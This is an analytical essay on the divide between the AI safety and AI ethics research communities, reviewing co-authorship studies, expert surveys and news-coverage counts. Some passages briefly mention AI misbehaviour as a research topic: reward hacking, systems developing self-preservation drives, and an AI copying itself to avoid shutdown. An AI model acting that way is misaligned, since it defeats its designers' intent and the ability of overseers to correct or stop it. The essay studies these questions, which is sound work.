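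Another remedy is to assess a risk separately from the politics of discussing it. Risk managers routinely rate dangers by their likelihood and potential damage, then decide whether to reduce or accept each one. An AI ethicist could use the same method to argue that governments were giving extinction risk too much weight, and an AI safety researcher could respond with evidence. The ethicist could still object separately that talk of extinction helps AI companies.

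But some critics believe the assessment is itself political, because whoever draws up the list of dangers decides which ones officials will discuss. These critics object to rating extinction alongside discrimination at all, and a shared method can't settle whether extinction belongs on the list.

### Money, power and missing measurements

Researchers who clear up their misunderstandings can still compete for the same grants. Häggström identifies competition for attention and resources, real or perceived, as the main source of conflict. He had expected each community to accuse the other of taking too much of both, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says he mostly sympathizes with AI safety. The imbalance could also arise because a community that is gaining money and influence has less reason to complain.

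Whether research on present harms and research on extinction compete for money depends on how much total funding grows. Suppose a fund gives 60% of its money to research on present harms and 40% to research on extinction, and then reverses the shares. Research on present harms will get less money than before unless the fund grows by at least half. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions could avoid disputes over priorities by giving each concern its own department, but somebody would still have to set the departments' budgets.

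Some objections are moral rather than financial. Bristow and colleagues report that several critics trace the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics, and Emily Bender has called talk of a "schism" between the communities ahistorical. Bristow and colleagues reply that people can support making AI safe while rejecting a particular group's version of that aim. The distinction is reasonable, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks cooperating with that group gives it respectability and power.

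The claim that the media overstate the conflict has little evidence behind it. When Bristow and colleagues make this claim, they cite only a June 2023 social media post by Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face. Mitchell knew the field well, but a post cannot establish what thousands of articles contained. Bristow and colleagues also say they believe that opponents of bridging the divide are a minority, but they cite no survey.

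Their paper contains some evidence that the hostility was real. They withheld several references to protect individuals, and considered the subject too sensitive to name the people who had commented on their drafts. One of the withheld references is their source for the claim that the perceived conflict affects how much people trust each other and work together. Readers therefore cannot check the claim that matters most for whether the two-camp story harms research.

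To show that journalists exaggerate the split, someone would have to compare how divided researchers appear in the coverage with how divided they actually are. Even a large gap would not show that the coverage had driven researchers apart, since they could have ignored the exaggerated stories.

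## The view that researchers are divided for reasons of their own

Researchers might be just as divided without media coverage. People who work on AI safety and AI ethics tend to come from different disciplines, hold different values, have different funders and disagree about what AI will be able to do. If these differences explain the division, the media's account of two camps is at worst a crude description of it, and better reporting would do little to bring the communities together.

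Emily Bender made a related objection in 2023. She argued that people who talk about a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety wrongly assume that the two were once a single community. If she is right, the press cannot have split them, and anyone hoping to reconcile the two fields would have to build a relationship between them for the first time.

### Separate beginnings

The history mostly supports Bender. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than any that existed. In 2016 a group of AI researchers turned such worries into an engineering agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what its designers wanted, as Colonel Hamilton's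 imaginary drone did. Another was scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check.

AI ethics began with systems already in use. Its researchers drew on philosophy and social theory to ask whom these systems harmed and who should be held responsible. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both fields further back, to the ethics of technology, the social study of science and safety engineering. The two fields may therefore share some origins, but that does not mean their members ever worked together.

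The two fields also publish in different places. AI ethics has had two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and much of its newest work appears in preprints and blog posts. A doctoral student could easily finish a thesis in one field without meeting anyone from the other.

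AI safety researchers and AI ethicists explain the same failure differently because of their training. If a system ranks older job applicants below younger ones, a safety researcher might say that the company gave it the wrong objective, while an ethicist might ask who had the power to choose the objective.

Each field also has its own complaint about the other. Many AI ethicists accept the distraction hypothesis. Roytburg and Miller use the term "scoping argument" for the engineering side's complaint that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a system. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) finds a philosophical disagreement behind the dispute over the 2023 open letters. Many AI ethicists think effective altruism gives too much weight to what can be measured and neglects other moral traditions, such as virtue ethics. People could hold all these opinions without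 being influenced by media coverage.

Funding is another plausible cause of the divide. Open Philanthropy's fellowships, for example, brought together students interested in catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller assert that separate funding helps sustain the divide, but they don't measure its effect, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the question to later research.

The dates support this view less than they seem to. The fields were separate well before the pause letter, but not before journalists became interested in AI risk. In 2016, two years before FAccT and AIES began, Crawford and Calo were already complaining that hypothetical situations dominated public debate. Nobody knows how the two fields would have developed without media coverage.

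### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and secure AI, covering 2020 to 2025. They drew up lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to remove papers that were not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers, about 6% of the original set, by 20,690 authors.

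Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety keywords. A paper with only safety keywords scored 1 and counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and anything in between counted as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors in the same way, using all their papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

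Homophily here is the share of co-authorship ties that join people in the same field. Suppose A, B and C study safety, and each has written with each of the other two. D, E and F study ethics and have done the same. C and D have also written a paper together. Six of the seven ties are within a field, so homophily is 86%. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, it would be about 40%, because six of the fifteen possible pairs share a field.

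In the real network, homophily was 83.1%. Among ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because each tie between the fields is included in both fields' totals. Likewise, in the network of six, three of each field's four ties are internal, or 75%.

The result is well above chance, since random partnerships between two groups of similar size would give about 50%. But it depends on how people who work in both fields are classified. If the paper by C and D used keywords from both lists, for example, C and D would both be mixed authors.

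| Treatment of C and D | Ties counted | Ties within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign each to their main field | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Put them in a third, mixed group | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Leave them out | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The same collaborations can produce a homophily figure anywhere from 43% to 100%, depending on how mixed authors are treated. This matters a great deal for the real network, where 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed, 1,233 had published only on safety, and 1,003 had published only on ethics.

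Roytburg and Miller do not say how they treated the mixed authors, but their percentages fit a network with only two groups. For every 100 ties between the fields, 73.5% implies about 277 ties within safety and 68.2% implies about 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, are within a field. They therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. If they left them out, the headline result covers only half the researchers, and if they assigned them to sides, many of the supposed specialists have worked on both subjects. Neither approach fits their statement that over four-fifths of collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

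Some of the 51% may also be specialists whom the keywords mislabelled as mixed. The safety list includes ordinary research terms such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias could count as mixed because it described how its results were validated. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. When Roytburg and Miller tried the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the labels still came from the keywords.

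Roytburg and Miller's other main claim is that links between the fields depend on very few people. In their summary, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 228 people, lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety researchers and ethics researchers. This is weak evidence that the links are unusually fragile, because when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the same share of authors still lay on 86.4% of the paths. Prolific authors connect most co-authorship networks, whatever the two groups are.

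The distances between researchers are also ambiguous. Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, below the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would have expected by chance. But they connected only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so by this measure AI ethicists were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Some of the apparent distance between the fields comes from the loose connections within AI ethics.

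Specialisation alone could also produce high homophily. Machine translation researchers write mostly with one another, and nobody takes this as a sign of hostility. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomised versions of itself but not with another pair of neighbouring fields, so it is unclear whether AI safety and AI ethics are unusually far apart.

### More silence than argument

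Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. They used a language model to score the full text of nearly all of them on how much each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

By these scores, 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field. Another 72 papers set the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them closely, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

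This fits poorly with the two-camp story, in which researchers are in an entrenched dispute, and better with Bender's account. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on the mathematics of fairness may leave out extinction because it is irrelevant to the topic. The dispute may also be more intense elsewhere, since their collection excludes social media and the online forums where AI safety researchers often argue.

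Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics and six from AI safety. This agrees with Häggström's impression that calls for the other community to step back come mainly from ethicists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications, but they sometimes changed their own judgement after reading the model's reasons, so the check was not fully independent.

The fields engaged with each other most often over values. About three in ten of the confrontational and bridging papers discussed moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. Some used a safety technique to teach a system moral principles, and others expressed doubt that anyone could combine people's conflicting values into a single target. None of the 91 confrontational and bridging papers addressed making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

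### What researchers expect AI to become

Researchers also disagree about whether people will be able to control advanced AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for patterns in such beliefs. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and the 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

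| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
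| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated were also more likely to think that AIs would remain tools and that people could switch them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, AIs will try to preserve themselves and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field identified the two clusters from correlations between answers and did not formally test whether respondents fell into two groups. The 77% who agreed that researchers should worry about catastrophe must include many people who otherwise leaned towards the "tool" view.

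Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But familiarity with this idea accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the belief that risks are overstated (r = −0.23). The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the idea.

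He also asked respondents to read one of four texts, ranging from an essay by Stuart Russell to a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions changed so little that the shift could have been due to chance. A single article evidently doesn't change many experts' minds, as one would expect if their disagreements have deeper causes.

The survey is weak evidence about the division between AI safety and AI ethics in particular. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was working. None of the nine statements concerned present harms. Respondents with the "tool" view tended to want human-level AI sooner, which makes them sound more like industry optimists than AI ethicists.

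The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which reports on a much more intensive study that gave people ample chance to change their minds. In the spring of 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were worried specialists whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

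The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, and both put the chance of it by 2100 at about 90%.

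The two groups differed over how fast the world changes and what counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that change is usually slow, and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

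Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. These forecasts predate the Hugging Face break-in by three years, so they don't show how the sceptics would respond to it.

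The study makes it hard to blame the whole disagreement on simplified news stories, because its participants had read far more than the news. But the organisers chose participants who already disagreed strongly, and the sceptics were mostly general forecasters and included no group of AI ethicists. The gap also looked smaller on other questions. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or another severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of an enormous disaster called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

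Results so far do not show whether superforecasters or specialists are more trustworthy forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate.

Newer evidence suggests that AI experts as a whole do not rank dangers by camp. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. The five they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years included dangerous capabilities and weapons, but also false information and the concentration of power. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10% for dangerous capabilities and also for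 inequality and unemployment.

A divided panel could also produce these panel-wide results. If half the experts worried only about weapons and the other half only about unemployment, both risks would still rank high. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether the same individuals worried about both.

### A division that coverage could still widen

Separate origins explain why the two fields started apart, but not why they have stayed apart, and they don't show whether the distance has grown. Even if Bender is entirely right about the history, reporters could still have given two groups who didn't know each other reasons to dislike each other.

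Roytburg and Miller's network combines papers from 2020 to 2025, so it cannot show whether the 2023 coverage affected the divide. Testing for an effect would require at least separate figures for earlier and later years, and a similar pair of fields that the press had ignored. The comparison is needed because, even if homophily had stayed at 83% throughout, the two communities might have grown closer without the coverage.

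Some of the supposedly independent causes may also depend on publicity. Donors and students learn about AI risk partly from the news, so coverage can influence which field gets money and recruits. Years of headlines may also have partly shaped researchers' views of what AI will be able to do, even if a single article shown in a survey makes no difference.

The adversarial collaboration offers slight evidence that public attention can also bring researchers closer together. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Presumably they thought this attention made action to reduce the risk more likely.

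## What news coverage of AI risk contains

Between 2022 and late 2024, journalists published far more articles about AI's present harms than about extinction. In a count that separates the two, extinction and loss of control appear in about 7% of the articles that report any harm or risk from AI, and in about 3% of all the AI articles the researchers examined. The distraction hypothesis assumes that journalists favour stories about extinction. This was wrong about the number of stories in those years, but it could still be right about their prominence, because a count gives the story that leads the evening news the same weight as one that hardly anyone reads.

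### How researchers count stories

In a content analysis, researchers first choose articles, usually by searching a news database for certain words within a range of dates. They then write a codebook, a set of instructions for deciding, for example, whether an article mentions extinction. People or a language model apply the codebook to every article, and the researchers check whether different coders give the same answers.

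A simple search brings in many articles that have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched twelve English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They kept the 8,924 in which AI was one of the three main topics. The share of AI coverage that concerns extinction could differ by a factor of five depending on which total is used as the denominator.

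Agreement between coders can also mislead when they are looking for something rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 articles and each marks five as being about extinction, but they choose different ones. They agree on 90 of the 100 articles without agreeing on a single extinction story. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

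The two coders disagree on 10% of articles, and chance alone would produce disagreement on about 9.5%, so alpha is about −0.05. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and roughly 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Language models can code thousands of articles cheaply, but two models may code the same article differently. Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a few keywords that captured the moral of each story. Human raters found most of both models' keywords at least moderately relevant, but the models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly. A result from a single model therefore needs checking against human judgement.

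### How often articles mention extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) starts from 1.2 million online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that matched at least one of 41 search terms. The researchers kept only articles from national news outlets with a political bias rating, and could download 42,853 of these, from 27 countries. GPT-4o then listed the AI harms and risks that each article reported. It found at least one in 16,312 articles, and sorted the harms and risks into categories.

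| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains only about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles, or 2.8%, even though it covers both extinction and losing control of AI systems in ways that lead to war. The number of articles mainly about extinction must be smaller, because an article can belong to several categories, and one sentence about extinction in a long piece on regulation could be enough to put it in this one.

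Existential risk looks rarer in news coverage when it is compared with all other AI risks combined than when it is compared with each one separately. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%, each a little under twice the share that mentioned existential risk. Existential risk appeared in about four times as many articles as environmental harm. On these figures, researchers who study AI's water and electricity use had more reason to feel neglected than those who study biased lending.

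Some risks outside the existential category are also possible future harms. The societal category, for example, includes predictions that AI will take people's jobs and a warning that people could lose control of the financial system.

GPT-4o probably overcounted existential risk. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the reported harms by hand, with close agreement (alpha = 0.97), and put 38 of them in the existential category. The model correctly identified 95% of those 38, but a quarter of the harms it placed in the category belonged elsewhere, so it applied the label about 48 times when there were 38 real cases. If its error rate was the same across the full dataset, the true share would be nearer 6% than 7%, though 38 cases are too few for a precise correction.

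In the model's instructions, as Allaham and colleagues printed them, the definition of "existential threats" is about unequal access to AI and seems to belong to another category. A model that followed it literally would have done very badly on the 38 cases. The model did well, so either the mistake is only in the printed version or the model relied on the category's name.

Missing articles are a more serious problem. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links kept the researchers from downloading nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, and nobody knows whether those resembled the ones they could download. If the missing articles reported harms just as often but mentioned existential risk twice as often, the overall share for existential risk would be about 13%, roughly level with discrimination. It would have to be much more common than that in the missing articles to overtake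 the societal category.

### Left, right and the meaning of "safety"

Six months later the same team published a count with different categories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covered the same period but only six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They could download just 17.5% of the 178,172 articles left after filtering. Of these, 12,385 reported negative impacts of AI, and nearly two-thirds of those came from American outlets. Pooling the six countries gives these shares:

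| Type of risk | Share of the 12,385 articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.1% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.0% |
| Privacy and security | 14.9% |
| Human–computer interaction, such as over-reliance | 9.3% |

The 19.1% covers more than articles about losing control of AI. The safety category includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes, even to the point of wiping out humanity, but it also includes systems that are unreliable, such as a chatbot that gets a sum wrong, or whose decisions nobody can explain. Some stories about catastrophe would fall under misuse instead, such as those about terrorists using AI to make a weapon. The earlier count drew on many of the same articles, and its 7.2% suggests that well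 under half of the safety category concerned catastrophe.

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets gave more attention than left-leaning outlets to misuse (43.1% of articles, compared with 36.2%) and less to socioeconomic and environmental harms (25.7%, compared with 36.7%).

They also reported discrimination and toxicity more often, in 36.1% of their articles against 24.9%. The examples differed with the outlets' politics. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because a facial recognition system had matched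 her to a carjacker. Two readers who tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI could therefore have almost opposite concerns.

The safety category contains a similar contrast. Right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI with dangerous capabilities, which might escape human control or bring about "some sort of existential catastrophe". Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT with no "real moral compass" and easily broken guardrails. The researchers based this contrast on selected examples and did not count how many safety articles took each approach. Their earlier study gives it modest support. Across all 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning outlets.

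The right-leaning group supplied fewer than 500 of the nearly 8,000 American articles, and its largest contributors were conservative commentary sites such as Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. It excluded business titles such as *Forbes* and Fox Business, which belonged to a separate centre-right group. That group gave more space to socioeconomic and environmental harms (40.2%) than the left-leaning outlets did.

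The pattern may not have lasted. In September 2026, the NewsBusters article *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) accused two television networks of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" to help the industry capture its regulators. One article can't show that conservative outlets had changed sides, but its argument closely resembles the one left-wing critics made in 2023.

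British research has also been mixed. Allaham and colleagues report that a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, bias and privacy. Roe and Perkins studied British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023 and found no strong sign of political polarisation.

### Whom reporters quote

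Before ChatGPT, critics of AI journalism mostly complained that it was too friendly to the industry. Nielsen summarises the evidence in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, including some from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which he directed. In a 2018 British study, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Researchers in Canada likewise found few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues reviewed 30 studies from various countries and concluded that most had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

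*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) connects the tone of an article to the people quoted in it. The study covers 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when these papers were publishing less about AI than they had in 2019. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article, and agreement between coders (alpha) was generally above 0.80.

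Of the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, 46% mainly described benefits and 37% mainly described costs. They then grouped the articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and counted university researchers who were developing the product as having a stake.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
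| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference is large, but the choice of source may not have caused it. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer, so the subject could determine both the source and the tone. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight mainly described drawbacks. It is hard to tell whether the activists made those stories critical or reporters called activists because the stories were already critical.

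Of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 38% still emphasised drawbacks, compared with 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*. In the *Times* articles, this was usually because the journalist had added criticisms. The *Journal* was the most positive of the three papers overall, and the *Post* was the most critical.

These articles mostly mentioned ordinary harms. Just over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Companies and developers were not using these newspapers to spread fear of extinction in 2021 and 2022. But executives' warnings became common only in 2023, so the articles provide little evidence about whether companies have promoted such fears since then.

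### From killer robots to ChatGPT

Older counts of news coverage also found little about catastrophe, although the subject was never absent. Fast and Horvitz's study of 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, as described by Anthis and colleagues, found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in health care.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched millions of articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI: as a competition, an economic gold rush, a threat to jobs, or a source of killer robots. Of 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, only 2.6% used any of the four. The killer robots frame mainly concerned autonomous weapons, but its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015 and had fallen to 0.2% by 2020.

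That figure shows the problems with counting keywords. It combines fear of armed drones with fear of extinction, and it would miss an article about superintelligence that used none of the chosen terms. The collection also included press releases from PR Newswire, which distributes company announcements and used the four frames more often than any newspaper did. Companies rarely warn in press releases that their products may end civilisation, so including these releases lowers the share.

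After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several researchers thought the tone of coverage had become more extreme. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that Roe and Perkins found British headlines in early 2023 were often sensational and tended towards warnings. It also cites a Columbia University study that found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions of the new systems. Nicholas Diakopoulos called the result "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". Two years later, he was one of the three researchers who counted articles and found that existential risk appeared in only a small share of them.

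These findings need not conflict. Roe and Perkins studied headlines, where editors have the most reason to be dramatic, and a frightening headline may be about cheating in schools. They also looked only at early 2023, a few months of the nearly three years that the later counts cover.

Some researchers read articles closely to find what the stories have in common, which a count of risks can't show. João Magalhães and Rik Smit did this with coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three newspapers, the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists presented AI as unavoidable rather than simply hyping it. In the coverage, governments, companies, experts and citizens were struggling over an uncertain outcome. All three papers often compared AI to nuclear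 weapons and climate change. Magalhães and Smit call this kind of coverage "mediated technological drama", and regard the journalists as actors in the drama as well as its narrators.

Their study adds to Entman's point about omissions because it suggests that journalists writing about extinction and journalists writing about biased hiring may disagree about everything else but still assume that companies will keep building and selling the technology. Magalhães argues that this assumption benefited large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology altogether. His argument has merit, but the three papers' coverage ended before many of the most prominent demands for a halt to AI development.

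### Gloom about AI and gloom in general

Piper and Pearman compared news coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

The search also returned articles that were mainly about other subjects but mentioned AI or matched by accident. In North America, 41% of these were negative. North American journalists were therefore less negative about AI than about other subjects, though more negative about AI than journalists elsewhere. Much of the apparent alarm about AI may be the usual tone of the news.

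Piper and Pearman also found that North American stories about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and that the gap shrank to five points after they adjusted for tone. The adjusted result is harder to interpret because a story with a cautionary moral usually has a negative tone, so the adjustment may remove part of the difference they wanted to explain. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence.

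The keywords that most distinguished North American coverage included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which sound more like complaints about companies than predictions of extinction.

### Share, volume and prominence

The best available estimate is that extinction or loss of control appeared in roughly 6% or 7% of free English-language articles about the harms and risks of AI between 2022 and 2024. That share may have changed a good deal since.

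Total coverage of AI risk has grown. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risks of any kind rose from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. If extinction had made up the same small share of those articles in both years, it would still have taken up about 25 times as much of the paper in 2025. A critic who says readers see far more about extinction than they used to could therefore be right even if extinction's share of AI coverage has not increased.

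In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of all stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. If existential risk still appeared in 2.8% of AI articles, it would have been in about one news story in 360. Simon did not measure that share, and his search ended before the burst of extinction coverage in September 2026, which Axios described as an online panic.

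A subject with a small share of coverage can still seem to be everywhere if its articles appear close together. Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 articles about AI risks in a year, 70 of them about extinction. If it spreads the other 930 evenly, about 36 will appear in any two weeks. If 40 of the extinction articles appear in the same two weeks, after a researcher resigns with a warning, more than half of the articles in that period will be about extinction, although the share for the year is only 7%. Bias and privacy may get more articles over the year without ever being concentrated in this way.

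A count of stories also leaves out their placement and readership. When ABC and NBC led their evening news with fears about AI in September 2026, each report counted as one story, the same as an item on a local website about a faulty chatbot. The science writer Matthew Hutson, quoted in Freethink, agrees with Ball that frightening stories attract more attention. If they are right, counting such stories underestimates how many people they reach. Measuring this would require data on audiences and placement, which Allaham and colleagues did not use.

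## Whether reading about extinction lowers concern about present harms

Survey experiments can measure how articles affect their readers, which counting articles cannot do. So far, these experiments give little support to the idea that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They provide much less evidence about whether extinction takes up newspaper space, research money or lawmakers' time. "Attention" can mean any of these things, so the distraction hypothesis could be true of one but not another.

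### Four meanings of attention

| Meaning | Typical measure | Must one issue lose when another gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Rating each risk from 1 to 10 | No, a person can raise every rating |
| Rank | Naming the most important problem | Yes, because only one can come first |
| News space | Number and placement of articles | Yes on a front page, but not always on a website |
| Money and policy effort | Grants, budgets and laws | Yes within a fixed budget, but not if new money arrives |

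A harm can fall in someone's ranking of worries without that person becoming less concerned about it. Suppose a woman rates her concern about biased hiring at 8 out of 10 and her concern about extinction at 5. After a week of alarming news, she rates extinction at 9 and biased hiring still at 8. A pollster who asked only for her biggest worry would wrongly conclude that she had become less concerned about biased hiring.

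In a review of earlier research in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) noted that survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked named four or five at most, on average. Experts' ratings and rankings can also differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, over-reliance on AI and its unsafe use came 20th out of 24 risks for severity but eighth when the experts each chose their three top concerns. Part of that gap may exist because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose any risk as a top concern.

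### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test of the distraction hypothesis is a set of three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, and nobody took part in more than one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

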